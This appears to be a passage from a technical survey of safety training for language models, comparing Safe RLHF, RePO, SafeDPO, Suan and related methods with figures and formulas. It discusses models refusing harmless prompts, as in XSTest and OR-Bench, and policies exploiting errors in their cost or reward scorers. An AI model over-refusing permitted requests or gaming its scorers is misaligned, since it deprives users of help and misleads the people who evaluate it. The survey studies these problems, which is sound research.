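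One such change is in the helpfulness score, where Yuan and colleagues give credit both for doing what the user asked and for indirect help, such as a clear explanation of a refusal, a safer alternative or general information. If a good refusal scores 0.8 instead of 0.4, the full answer is worth the risk only when the chance of a violation is below 11%. Rewarding better refusals therefore makes the policy more cautious as well as more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) also aims for more constructive responses, but it keeps the existing refusal boundary and changes what the model offers when it declines.

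OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour to fit the method. The test used to be whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing, and is now whether the response would make the harm materially easier to carry out. The model can answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods, but not a procedure. If the user states an intention to do harm, the model should refuse to give even general information.

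Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, one with refusals and one with safe-completions. They sampled four responses from each version to about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts and had a reasoning model grade them. The safe-completions version was safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about as safe on the rest, apart from a small decline on openly malicious requests about illicit activity. Among safe responses to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that rise comes from the scale itself, which by definition gives a bare refusal the lowest score.

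People who had not seen OpenAI's policy reached similar verdicts on 2,000 prompts. They rated 90% of the safe-completions version's responses as safe, against 87% for the other version. They found the safe-completions version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

The unsafe responses also became less severe. On prompts about biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5's reasoning model. Those two models differ in many other ways, but the controlled pair showed the same tendency.

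The graded safety score has an advantage over refusal training in teaching a model where harm begins. On the earlier 0 to 10 scale of operational detail, a model can satisfy refusal training by giving either no answer or a full one. If the model instead gets more reward for a level 4 overview than for a refusal, and no reward at level 8, training encourages answers in between, where the boundary lies. What the model learns there still depends on how accurately the safety scorer grades those answers. Yuan and colleagues compared their method with refusal training and not with a Lagrangian constraint, so their results don't show whether Safe RLHF would have done as well with the same model and scorers.

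## Limits stricter than an average

Suppose a cost model scores nine of a policy's responses at −5 and the tenth at +20. The average is −2.5, so the policy meets a limit of zero even though one response in ten is badly harmful. Counting negative scores as 0 raises the average to +2, which exceeds the limit.

The mix of prompts can also hide harmful answers. If the limit is an average score of zero, a policy that scores −5 on every easy prompt and +20 on every dangerous one stays within it as long as dangerous prompts make up no more than a fifth of the total. Adding easy prompts, such as recipe requests and homework questions, to the training set lowers the average without changing any answer to a dangerous prompt.

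### Penalising each harmful response

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this flaw "safety compensation". To show that it occurs in real training, they picked prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was already below zero, even though nearly half of its responses had costs above zero. Safe RLHF had no violation of the average limit to correct, and it left about a third of the responses in each training batch with costs above zero.

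Their remedy, rectified policy optimization (RePO), sets every negative cost to zero before averaging:

$$\max_{\theta}\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{C(x,y),\,0\}\big]$$

The drift penalty stays in place. An average of numbers that are never negative is zero only if all of them are zero. Holding this average at zero is therefore the same as requiring a cost of zero or less for every response, which is the condition Dai and colleagues originally wanted.

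In the earlier example of the would-be serial killer, the policy met the average limit while giving the instructions 28.6% of the time, because refusals, with a cost of −2, offset the instructions, with a cost of 5. RePO counts negative costs as zero, so refusals no longer offset the instructions. The probability of giving the instructions is 4.7% at a λ of 2 and 0.03% at a λ of 3. It never reaches zero, so the average violation doesn't either, and λ keeps rising. Peng and colleagues therefore cap λ, at 15 in their experiment with Alpaca, which means that training moves towards the strict condition but does not enforce it.

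In each update, Peng and colleagues sort the responses by the sign of their cost. They score harmless responses on reward alone and harmful ones on the same blend of reward and cost as in Safe RLHF. This objective doesn't favour a cost of −10 over one of −0.1. A policy could therefore meet the strict condition with responses at −0.1, which annotators would call harmful about 48% of the time if scores mean what they do in the cost model's loss. Peng and colleagues added no safety margin like the −3 limit in Safe RLHF, but their average costs still ended up far below zero.

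| Policy | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before safety training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B with Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B with RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, before safety training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B with Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B with RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

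The two Safe RLHF policies show the flaw. Their average costs are far below zero, yet 9% of one policy's responses and 23% of the other's have costs above zero. RePO cut these shares to 4% and 9%. It also left both policies slightly more helpful than before safety training, as measured by the reward model.

Peng and colleagues trained against the same cost model used in this comparison. GPT-4o, which was not used in training, rated responses to prompts that came mostly from other collections. RePO also did better in GPT-4o's ratings, but GPT-4o still rated more than a quarter of RePO's responses unsafe.

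Peng and colleagues attribute the gap between the two methods to the rectified penalty, but the settings also differed. For Alpaca, they compared RePO with a model that Dai and colleagues had already released. For Llama, they trained both policies themselves but used a learning rate two and a half times as high for RePO.

### A fixed penalty and its proof

In Certifiable Safe RLHF, Pandit and colleagues also ignore negative values, but only after averaging. In the opening example, the average is already within the limit, so their fixed penalty is zero even though a tenth of the responses are harmful. They think a limit on every response would mean training against the single worst violation, which they consider brittle. RePO avoids this by averaging the violations instead of taking the largest.

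Their theorem covers the policy that maximises reward minus this penalty, with rewards between −*R*max and *R*max. According to the theorem, this policy earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit, and a λ of *R*max/ε keeps its excess over the limit to at most ε. The earlier counterexample contradicts the second claim, and the proof shows why.

Suppose the chosen policy exceeds the limit by more than ε. Its reward is at most *R*max, so after the penalty its total is below *R*max − λε. With λ at *R*max/ε, the total is below zero. Pandit and colleagues then take the best policy within the limit to have a total of at least zero, which would make it the better choice. But that policy pays no penalty, so its total is simply its average reward, which can be as low as −*R*max. To rule out the violation in every case, *R*max − λε must be no higher than −*R*max, which requires

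$$\lambda \ge \frac{2R_{\max}}{\epsilon}$$

The original bound holds if the best policy within the limit has an average reward of zero or more. Adding a constant to every reward so that none is negative doesn't help, because the rewards then run from 0 to 2*R*max and the bound doubles anyway.

The correction matters less in practice because Pandit and colleagues choose a moderate λ by trying several values. Their cost model scores responses from 0 to 1, and scores above 0.5 count as unsafe. If rewards ran from −10 to 10, the corrected bound would require a λ of 400 to guarantee an average cost within 0.05 of the limit. At a λ of 30, it would allow an excess of 0.67. With the limit at 0.5, no policy could exceed it by more than 0.5 because scores stop at 1, so the theorem would guarantee nothing.

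Pandit and colleagues also tried a fixed λ of 30. Their cost model classified every response as safe, but helpfulness fell sharply. With a λ that varied between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreaks were unsafe. They attribute this to the instability of a changing λ, but the fixed λ was also at least three times as large, which could also explain the difference. The loss of helpfulness is surprising, since a penalty only on the excess over the limit should be zero once the average cost is within it. It may occur because training estimates the average from small batches. Some batches will exceed the limit by chance, and a large λ then strongly penalizes any response with a high cost.

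People judged the finished model more harmless than a Safe RLHF model on 677 of 1,172 prompts and less harmless on 455. Pandit and colleagues changed both the cost model and the penalty, so this result does not show how much the penalty contributed.

### Choosing a response at generation time

A developer can also apply the trade-off after training, when the model answers a user. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* takes this approach. Pandit and colleagues do so by sampling *N* candidate responses to a prompt and returning the one with the highest value of

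$$R(x,y_i) - \lambda \max\{C(x,y_i) - d,\; 0\}$$

The highest cost allowed is *d*. The penalty applies to each candidate separately, so a low cost for one candidate cannot offset a high cost for another. Pandit and colleagues report over 90% safe responses with ten candidates, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF.

They also prove that the chosen response exceeds *d* by at most ε, provided that λ is large enough and at least one candidate is within the limit. This proof has the same gap as the theorem, so λ again has to be twice as large if rewards can be negative. The condition on the candidates is a bigger restriction. If half of a model's responses to a prompt are harmful, all ten candidates will be harmful about one time in a thousand. If a jailbreak raises the share to 95%, all ten will be harmful 60% of the time.

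Sampling more candidates raises the chance of getting a harmless one, but also the chance that one scores much better than it deserves. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that a larger *N* may not give better results when scorers are imperfect. They suggest choosing a candidate at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen, so that the outcome depends less on a single mistaken score.

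### Testing the trained model

Training can also produce a policy that exceeds even an average limit, because developers estimate the average from samples. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a final test on prompts kept out of training. If the policy fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

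To make a pass more likely, they train against a deliberately pessimistic limit:

$$\text{mean}(C) + K\cdot \text{SD}(C) \le \tau$$

SD, the standard deviation, measures how widely the costs spread, and τ is the limit. *K* depends on the sample sizes and on δ, the chance of error the developer accepts. The researchers make *K* larger than a single test would require, because a policy adjusted many times in training on the same data will look better on those data than it is. With their settings and a batch of 128 responses, *K* is about 0.5.

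The costs in the opening example have a mean of −2.5 and a standard deviation of 7.5, so the left-hand side is about +1.2 and the policy fails a limit of zero. This version of the constraint also changes how much each response affects the update. For this policy, an extra unit of cost on the response at +20 counts three times as much as one on a response at −5. But the standard deviation rises with spread in either direction, so with *K* at 0.5 the update discourages responses whose cost is more than two standard deviations *below* the average, which are the ones the cost model rates safest.

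The final test uses a narrower margin:

$$\text{mean}(C) + t\,\frac{\text{SD}(C)}{\sqrt{m}} \le \tau$$

Here *m* is the number of held-out responses, and *t* is about 1.28 when δ is 10%. With the 4,000 held-out responses that Chittepu and colleagues used, the margin for the opening example is 0.15, so the upper bound is −2.35 and the policy passes. More data would make the developer more confident that the average is below zero, but the policy would still give a badly harmful response one time in ten. The pessimistic limit discourages such policies during training, but the guarantee covers only the average.

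According to the theorem, the algorithm has at most a probability δ of returning a policy whose average cost exceeds the limit. The theorem assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for thousands of responses unless a few extreme costs dominate. It also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test, but attackers have strong reason to send different prompts. Even with the same mix, a type of response that occurs once in 10,000 responses would be missing from a sample of 4,000 about two-thirds of the time.

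Chittepu and colleagues ran the whole procedure 30 times on a small model, with δ at 10%, and it never returned a policy above the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 runs without a failure would happen only 4% of the time. But every policy passed the final test, so the trials don't show whether the test would reject a policy above the limit.

Another experiment tested Safe RLHF and the new method once each at five limits from 0 down to −12. Safe RLHF met the limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while the new method met all five. GPT-4o-mini then compared the two methods' responses to 100 test prompts. For harmlessness, it preferred the new method's responses 46 times and Safe RLHF's 29 times, a difference that chance could just about explain.

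A more basic problem is that Chittepu and colleagues trained the cost model on rankings alone, without the harm labels that set the zero point in Safe RLHF. An average cost below zero is therefore weak evidence that people would call the responses harmless, even if the developer is confident about the average.

### Keeping every intermediate policy within the limit

The final test checks only the finished policy. Earlier versions may break the limit while λ is still too low. This does little damage if their responses go only to the scorers, but it matters if the model talks to real users or operates real software while it learns. Learning without breaking the limit during training is called safe exploration.

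A developer could attempt this by running the held-out test before accepting each update, but the chances of error would add up. If each of 100 tests had a 10% chance of passing a bad policy, at least one mistake would be almost certain. To keep the total chance at 10%, each test could have only a 0.1% chance of error, which would make the margin about 2.4 times as wide. Each test would also need new responses, so 100 tests of 4,000 responses each would take 400,000. The same problem affects a developer who gets "No Solution Found", retrains and tests again. After five attempts at 10% each, the chance of passing a bad policy could be as high as 41%.

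The starting policy would also have to be within the limit, which would rule out Alpaca-7B, whose average cost on Peng and colleagues' test prompts was 6.24. The developer would have to start with an overcautious model and train it to answer more, but that model might never sample the useful answers it has to learn.

### Constraining the whole distribution

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole distribution of a policy's costs with that of the reference model. If both sets of costs are sorted from lowest to highest and the policy's cost is no higher than the reference model's at every position, the policy's costs are lower in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance. Its average cost, its median cost and the cost of its worst tenth are then no higher than the reference model's.

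Few policies improve at every position, so the researchers set a target for the total improvement instead:

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\{Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q) - Q(q),\; 0\}\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

*Q*(*q*) is the cost at position *q* in the policy's sorted list, so *Q*(0.9) is the cost that 90% of its responses do not exceed. *Q*ref is the corresponding cost for the reference model. The weight *w*(*q*) determines how much each position counts, and κ is the improvement required. In training, the method estimates the costs at these positions from samples and credits a response for each position where the response's cost is no higher than the estimate.

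The constraint counts improvements but subtracts nothing where the policy gets worse. Suppose every response from the reference model scores 0 and the target κ is 4. With equal weights, the policy in the opening example improves nine-tenths of the list by 5, which comes to 4.5. It meets the target even though the worst tenth has gone from 0 to 20. Chittepu and colleagues guarantee a lower weighted risk only if such losses disappear, which they say typically happens near the end of training.

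Putting all the weight on the worst tenth fixes this example, since the policy improves nothing there and scores 0. That weighting corresponds to conditional value at risk (CVaR), a standard measure of financial risk that averages the worst outcomes. But gains across most of the worst tenth could still outweigh a loss in the worst hundredth.

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, three times with each of seven weightings and three times with Safe RLHF. They then tested the resulting models on prompts from HarmBench, a collection of adversarial prompts, and had GPT-4o-mini judge which of two responses was less harmful. Neither HarmBench nor GPT-4o-mini was used in training. The table shows wins and losses against Safe RLHF, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

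| Weighting | Safe according to the cost model | HarmBench wins | HarmBench losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Around the 90th percentile | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| Worst tenth only (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Rising in a straight line | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| Rising as a power | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| Rising exponentially | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| Wang distortion (from insurance) | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% |

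On its own test prompts, Safe RLHF scored 93% by the same cost model, and two of the seven weightings scored lower. With equal weights, the new method also lost slightly more HarmBench comparisons than it won, which suggests that any benefit comes from the extra weight on high costs. The power weighting had the clearest lead, about 10 points, and its wins and losses varied by only 2 or 3 points between runs. For most of the other weightings, the lead was no larger than the variation between runs. Safe RLHF and all seven weightings beat the model from before safety training by a wide margin.

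The ranking of the weightings also depends on which judge is used. According to the cost model, the CVaR weighting had the highest share of safe responses and the weighting around the 90th percentile had the lowest, but on HarmBench the CVaR weighting's lead was less than half as large as the other's. Differences in the prompts and random variation may explain some of this. The methods also used different reinforcement learning algorithms, so the comparison with Safe RLHF doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint.

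This cost model, too, learned only from rankings. Comparing the policy with a reference model cancels any constant added to every score, but rankings also allow each prompt's scores to have a different arbitrary offset. These offsets cancel when a developer compares two policies' average costs on the same prompts. When the developer sorts the costs instead, the offsets remain and can decide which prompts fall in the worst tenth.

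### Guarantees about scores

All of these methods take the cost model's scores as the measure of harm. Suppose that the harmful response in the opening example avoids whatever the cost model has learned to recognise and scores −5 like the other nine:

| Measure | Harmful response scored +20 | Harmful response scored −5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | −2.5 | −5 |
| Average of the positive parts | 2 | 0 |
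| Average plus half the standard deviation | 1.25 | −5 |
| Average of the worst tenth | 20 | −5 |

The three stricter measures catch the harmful response only when the cost model scores it correctly. If the score is wrong, a larger held-out sample would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error. Further training would then not penalize the response, and if it is more helpful than a refusal, the reward would make it more common.

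A stricter limit does more damage when the cost model mistakes a harmless response for a harmful one. If the model gives a harmless history lesson about explosives a score of +2, a single response at −2 offsets it under an average limit, and the policy can keep giving the lesson. RePO penalises the lesson every time. If the lesson has a reward of 6, a refusal has a reward of 1 and λ is 15, the lesson is worth 6 − 30 = −24, far less than the refusal. The earlier estimate for the third round of Safe RLHF suggests that such errors may be common. Peng and colleagues tested their policies mainly on prompts meant to provoke harm, and HarmBench consists of such prompts, so neither set of results shows how many harmless questions the stricter limits taught the models to refuse.

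## Training on pairs of safe and harmful responses

Safe RLHF and its stricter successors depend on a cost model's scores. A developer can instead train the policy directly on the annotators' pairs. Most methods of this kind build on direct preference optimization (DPO). Its loss depends only on the probabilities the policy assigns to the two responses in each pair, so training needs neither a reward model nor newly sampled responses.

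### A loss on the policy itself

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the best possible policy under a drift penalty. It has the same tilted form as in Safe RLHF, but without the cost:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

*Z*(*x*), the sum over every possible response that nobody can compute, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

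$$R(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

*Z*(*x*) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only the difference between their rewards. Putting the policy in training in place of π* gives a loss that a developer can compute from one pair, where *y*₊ is the preferred response and *y*₋ the other:

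$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_- \mid x)}\right)$$

Suppose the reference model gives the would-be serial killer the refusal and the instructions 20% of the time each, and β is 0.1. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. If training raises the refusal to 40% and cuts the instructions to 2%, the ratios become 2 and 0.1. Their logarithms differ by 3.00, multiplying by β gives 0.30, and the loss falls to 0.555.

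Each update raises the log-probability of *y*₊ and lowers that of *y*₋ with equal weight. The weight starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the model shifts towards *y*₊ and away from *y*₋, reaching 0.43 in this example. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate. With the weighting, DPO matched or beat reinforcement learning on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, in models of up to six billion parameters.

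DPO trains a model to favor whichever response in a pair is ranked higher. If annotators rank by helpfulness, they prefer harmful instructions to a refusal, and training makes the instructions more probable relative to the refusal. To prevent this, harm labels have to change either the ranking or the choice of pairs.

### Keeping the multiplier

*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) keeps the reward model *R*, the cost model *C* and the Lagrange multiplier λ, but replaces reinforcement learning with direct preference optimization (DPO). For a given λ, the method scores every response in the dataset by *R* − λ*C* and uses the scores to draw new preferences from the Bradley–Terry formula. It then trains a policy on these preferences with DPO, estimates the policy's average cost and adjusts λ.

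With the earlier rewards and costs for the two responses to the would-be serial killer, the new preferences favour the instructions 98.5% of the time when λ is 0.4 and the refusal 99.9% of the time when λ is 2.

With a cost limit of zero, Liu and colleagues' constrained DPO policy did best at a λ of 0.4, with an average reward of 4.26 and an average cost of −0.58. Dai and colleagues' released first-round model had an average reward of 0.39 and an average cost of −11.64. That cost was much further below the limit than necessary, and the model came from a different starting model, so the comparison is weak evidence about the training methods. The constrained DPO policy's costs had a standard deviation of 16.7. If they were spread evenly around the average, nearly half of its responses had costs above zero.

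### Putting the limit into the pairs

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, drop the cost model as well. They aim for the condition that Dai and colleagues first wanted, under which no response has a cost above zero, and treat the reward of every harmful response as minus infinity. Any harmless response then beats any harmful one, so a developer can apply the condition by editing a dataset of helpfulness rankings:

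| More helpful response | Less helpful response | What SafeDPO does with the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmless or harmful | Keeps the order |
| Harmful | Harmless | Swaps the two |
| Harmful | Harmful | Discards the pair |

The loss is DPO's with an optional margin, Δ:

$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_- \mid x)} - (h_- - h_+)\,\Delta\right)$$

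Here *h* is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one, so the margin applies only when the pair contains one of each. Kim and colleagues prove that the best policy for this loss assigns zero probability to harmful responses if the reference model gives every prompt some minimum chance of a harmless response.

Kim and colleagues also prove that the margin leaves the best policy unchanged, though it changes training a great deal. At their margin of 10, the weight on a mixed pair starts at 0.99995 instead of 0.5, and the two log ratios have to differ by 100 before it falls to 0.5. At a margin of 50, the model became less helpful, which they compare to the degeneration that Rafailov and colleagues saw without weighting.

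The proof concerns the whole distribution of responses, while training uses only the pairs in the dataset. SafeDPO also discards pairs in which both responses are harmful. These made up 44% of pairs in the first round of Safe RLHF, and their prompts may be among the most dangerous. A cost model learns from these pairs which response is worse.

Kim and colleagues trained several versions of Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K and compared them on held-out prompts from the same dataset. They also checked for over-refusal with XSTest, which mixes safe and unsafe prompts. In the table, "Filtered pairs" means ordinary DPO after removing every pair whose more helpful response was harmful. A reward model scored helpfulness, on a scale where the starting model scores 0 and DPO on helpfulness scores 10.

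| Model | Harmless, by cost model | Harmless, by GPT-4 | Helpfulness | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Harmless answers to unsafe XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.5% | 53.0% | 0 | – | – |
| DPO on helpfulness | 37.6% | 43.4% | 10 | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO, filtered pairs | 49.8% | 58.7% | 9.1 | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO on harmlessness | 75.7% | 83.8% | 0.5 | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 89.0% | 96.6% | 4.2 | 3.2% | 84.5% |
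| SafeDPO | 96.9% | 100% | 4.6 | 12.4% | 100% |

The weak result for filtered pairs shows the importance of the pairs that SafeDPO swaps, in which the harmful response is the more helpful one. Without them, the harmless response in every mixed pair is also the more helpful one, so a policy can fit the data by preferring helpfulness alone. The margin cannot replace these pairs, since adding it to DPO on filtered pairs raised the share of harmless responses only to 62%. Adding it to DPO on harmlessness rankings, which also place harmless responses above harmful ones, raised the share to 94%.

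SafeDPO's lead over Safe RLHF nearly disappears when people judge the responses. On 100 test prompts, they rated 94.3% of SafeDPO's responses safe and 49.9% helpful, compared with 93.2% and 49.7% for Safe RLHF. On XSTest, SafeDPO gave no harmful answers to the 200 unsafe prompts, while Safe RLHF gave 31. However, SafeDPO refused 31 of the 250 safe prompts, while Safe RLHF refused 8. Kim and colleagues attribute SafeDPO's refusals to the strict condition, which they say may make the model cautious when a harmless prompt uses the same words as a harmful one.

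### When both responses become less probable

In the earlier DPO example, training raised the probability of the refusal from 20% to 40% and cut that of the instructions to 2%. Suppose it had instead cut the refusal to 10% and the instructions to 0.5%. The refusal would still be 20 times as probable as the instructions, so the loss would still be 0.555. But the policy would give some other response 89.5% of the time instead of 58%, and the loss does not depend on what that response is.

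Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of the preferred responses. This is harmless if the probability moves to equally good responses. But in their simplest test, they trained small models on one prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

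They explain this by the geometry of the model's word representations. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and DPO moves the model's internal state in the direction of the preferred word's numbers minus the other word's. In a toy example, suppose each word has a single number for how negative it is, with "No" at 3, "Never" at 4 and "Yes" at −3. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the state moves by 3 minus 4, or −1, and each word's score changes by its number times −1. The score of "No" falls by 3 and that of "Never" by 4, which widens the gap between them as intended, but the score of "Yes" rises by 3.

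The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, sampled two responses to each prompt and trained the models to prefer refusals. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training cut the refusal rate on these training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

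To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity from the model's hidden states:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_+, H_- \rangle - \lVert H_+ \rVert^2$$

*H*₊ and *H*₋ are the sums of the model's hidden vectors over the tokens of the preferred response and the other response, respectively. Training on pairs with higher scores lowered the preferred response's probability more. Pairs of two refusals, or of two compliant answers, tended to score higher than pairs with one of each. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates, as did training on more varied responses with human labels. Adding ordinary training on the preferred responses kept their probability from falling but raised refusal rates less than filtering the pairs by score did.

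This complicates the case for near misses. Two responses that differ in one dangerous sentence would teach a cost model a lot about the boundary, but training on the same pair with DPO might make both responses less probable. It is uncertain how far this applies, because responses that share wording don't necessarily have a high CHES score. Razin and colleagues found that the number of edits between two responses did not predict displacement.

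Several groups proposed remedies in 2026:

- *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the Kullback–Leibler penalty from which DPO derives its loss.
- *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the push on a rejected response that is already very improbable.
- *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) treats DPO's widening gap as a mere proxy for the real aim. It looks for small changes to the model that make the preferred response more probable and the other less so.
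- *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) adds ordinary training on the preferred responses to DPO and reports that this largely suppressed the fall in their probability. It did not test whether displacement would have occurred without the addition.

Displacement does not always make a model less safe. When Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, trained Gemma-2 with DPO and with SafeDPO, the probability of preferred responses fell markedly, yet both methods made the model much safer. The trained models did, however, refuse more harmless requests and give worse answers.

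### A push that stops sooner

Cherednichenko and Klypa trace these problems to the weights in DPO's updates. Since DPO measures each response against the reference model, it gives a pair a starting weight of 0.5 even if the policy already strongly prefers the safe response. Their method, also called Suan, compares the two probabilities directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Suan}} = -\ln\sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi(y_- \mid x)} + \tau\right) + \beta \sum_{y \in \{y_+,\,y_-\}} \ln\cosh\!\left(\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

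With τ at 1, their chosen setting, a pair whose safe response is already 20 times as probable as the harmful one gets a weight of 0.018. The second term pulls both responses back towards their probabilities under the reference model, so it resists displacement of the safe response but also resists lowering the probability of the harmful one. If Suan trained only on the pair that starts at 20% each, with β at 0.1, the refusal would settle at about 71% and the instructions at about 5.6%. By contrast, DPO's loss would keep falling as long as the gap widened.

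Direct comparison also favours short responses, because every extra token lowers a response's probability. A brief refusal may already be far more probable than a particular page of harmful instructions. Suan would then barely change the probability of either response, even though the policy might still write other harmful instructions.

Cherednichenko and Klypa used each method to train eight open models with seven to twelve billion parameters. They also included identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two responses. The table shows their results averaged over the eight models. The first column covers four sets of malicious prompts. The quality score, from 1 to 5, is for three sets of ordinary requests. OR-Bench, like XSTest, contains harmless prompts that look harmful, and MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

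| Method | Unsafe answers to malicious prompts | XSTest refusals | OR-Bench refusals | Quality | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 41.8% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.05 | 59.0% |
| DPO | 6.1% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.69 | 54.6% |
| IPO | 26.1% | 7.1% | 4.0% | 3.98 | 58.3% |
| SafeDPO | 3.6% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 2.70 | 49.9% |
| Suan | 11.7% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.16 | 57.7% |

Suan refused harmless requests far less often than DPO or SafeDPO and gave better answers. When a user asked how to create a harmless virtual virus for teaching, the DPO model replied that doing so was illegal, while the Suan model explained how to plan one and test it in isolation.

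The paper's claim of "superior safety alignment" holds only for this balance of aims. Suan gave nearly twice as many unsafe answers as DPO, and DPO was safer in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and prompt set. Cherednichenko and Klypa discount low rates of unsafe answers where a model's general quality had collapsed. That is reasonable, since a model can avoid unsafe answers by writing nonsense, but DPO's average quality had not fallen that far.

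The comparison also favours Suan because Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned its settings on one of the eight models with three of the same test sets, but used published defaults for the other methods. They report a peak learning rate 200 times the one in Kim and colleagues' experiments. They applied it to a small set of added weights, which usually tolerates higher rates, but it may have contributed to SafeDPO's poor quality scores. They did not test jailbreaks or compare Suan with Safe RLHF.

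### What the cost model was for

Direct training saves time mostly by dropping reinforcement learning. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, SafeDPO took 23 minutes, while Safe RLHF took nearly ten hours, over nine of them in reinforcement learning. SafeDPO also keeps two networks in memory instead of six and needs no harmlessness rankings. Its results varied less too. Over three runs, the standard error of its average cost was 0.13, compared with 0.63 for Safe RLHF.

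Direct training also gives the policy no separate scorer to exploit. When Kim and colleagues used scorers almost identical to those in Safe RLHF's training, the Safe RLHF policy scored about twice as high on helpfulness as the policy trained by DPO on helpfulness. With later scorers from the same project, the DPO policy scored more than twice as high as the Safe RLHF policy.

But without a cost model, nothing scores the new responses that the policy starts to write. The pairs contain an earlier model's responses, so the policy can learn about other responses only by generalising from those examples. Negative preference optimization, which is DPO without the preferred response, has the same limitation.

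The trained policy contains an implied reward, the logarithm of its probability ratio to the reference model, but this can't serve as a harm score because it combines helpfulness with safety. The cancelled *Z*(*x*) also leaves every prompt with its own unknown offset, so a developer can't set one threshold for all prompts. A cost model trained only on rankings has the same limitation. The developer also can't tell from the implied reward whether a refusal came from recognising harm or from reacting to an alarming word. With a separate cost model, the developer can test this directly and use the scores to filter another model's responses or choose among several candidates.

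A developer who wants such a score can still train a cost model alongside a SafeDPO policy and use it only to check the policy. Training a cost model took 19 minutes in Kim and colleagues' experiments. Because the policy would never train against the cost model, it would have less opportunity to exploit that model's mistakes, but any errors in their shared labels would affect both.

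## Training against harmful responses alone

SafeDPO needs a refusal to pair with the harmful instructions. A developer who has only the harmful response, such as a reply that a user has reported or the output of a successful jailbreak, can still train the policy to make that response less probable. The methods for doing this differ mainly in how strongly they push the probability down as it falls. In their basic forms, they don't specify what the policy should write instead.

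### Gradient ascent and collapse

Ordinary training makes an example more probable by lowering its prediction loss, which is minus the logarithm of its probability. Gradient ascent raises that loss instead. Written as a quantity to minimise, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}} = \ln \pi(y \mid x)$$

A probability can always get closer to zero, so this quantity falls without limit and training never reaches a solution.

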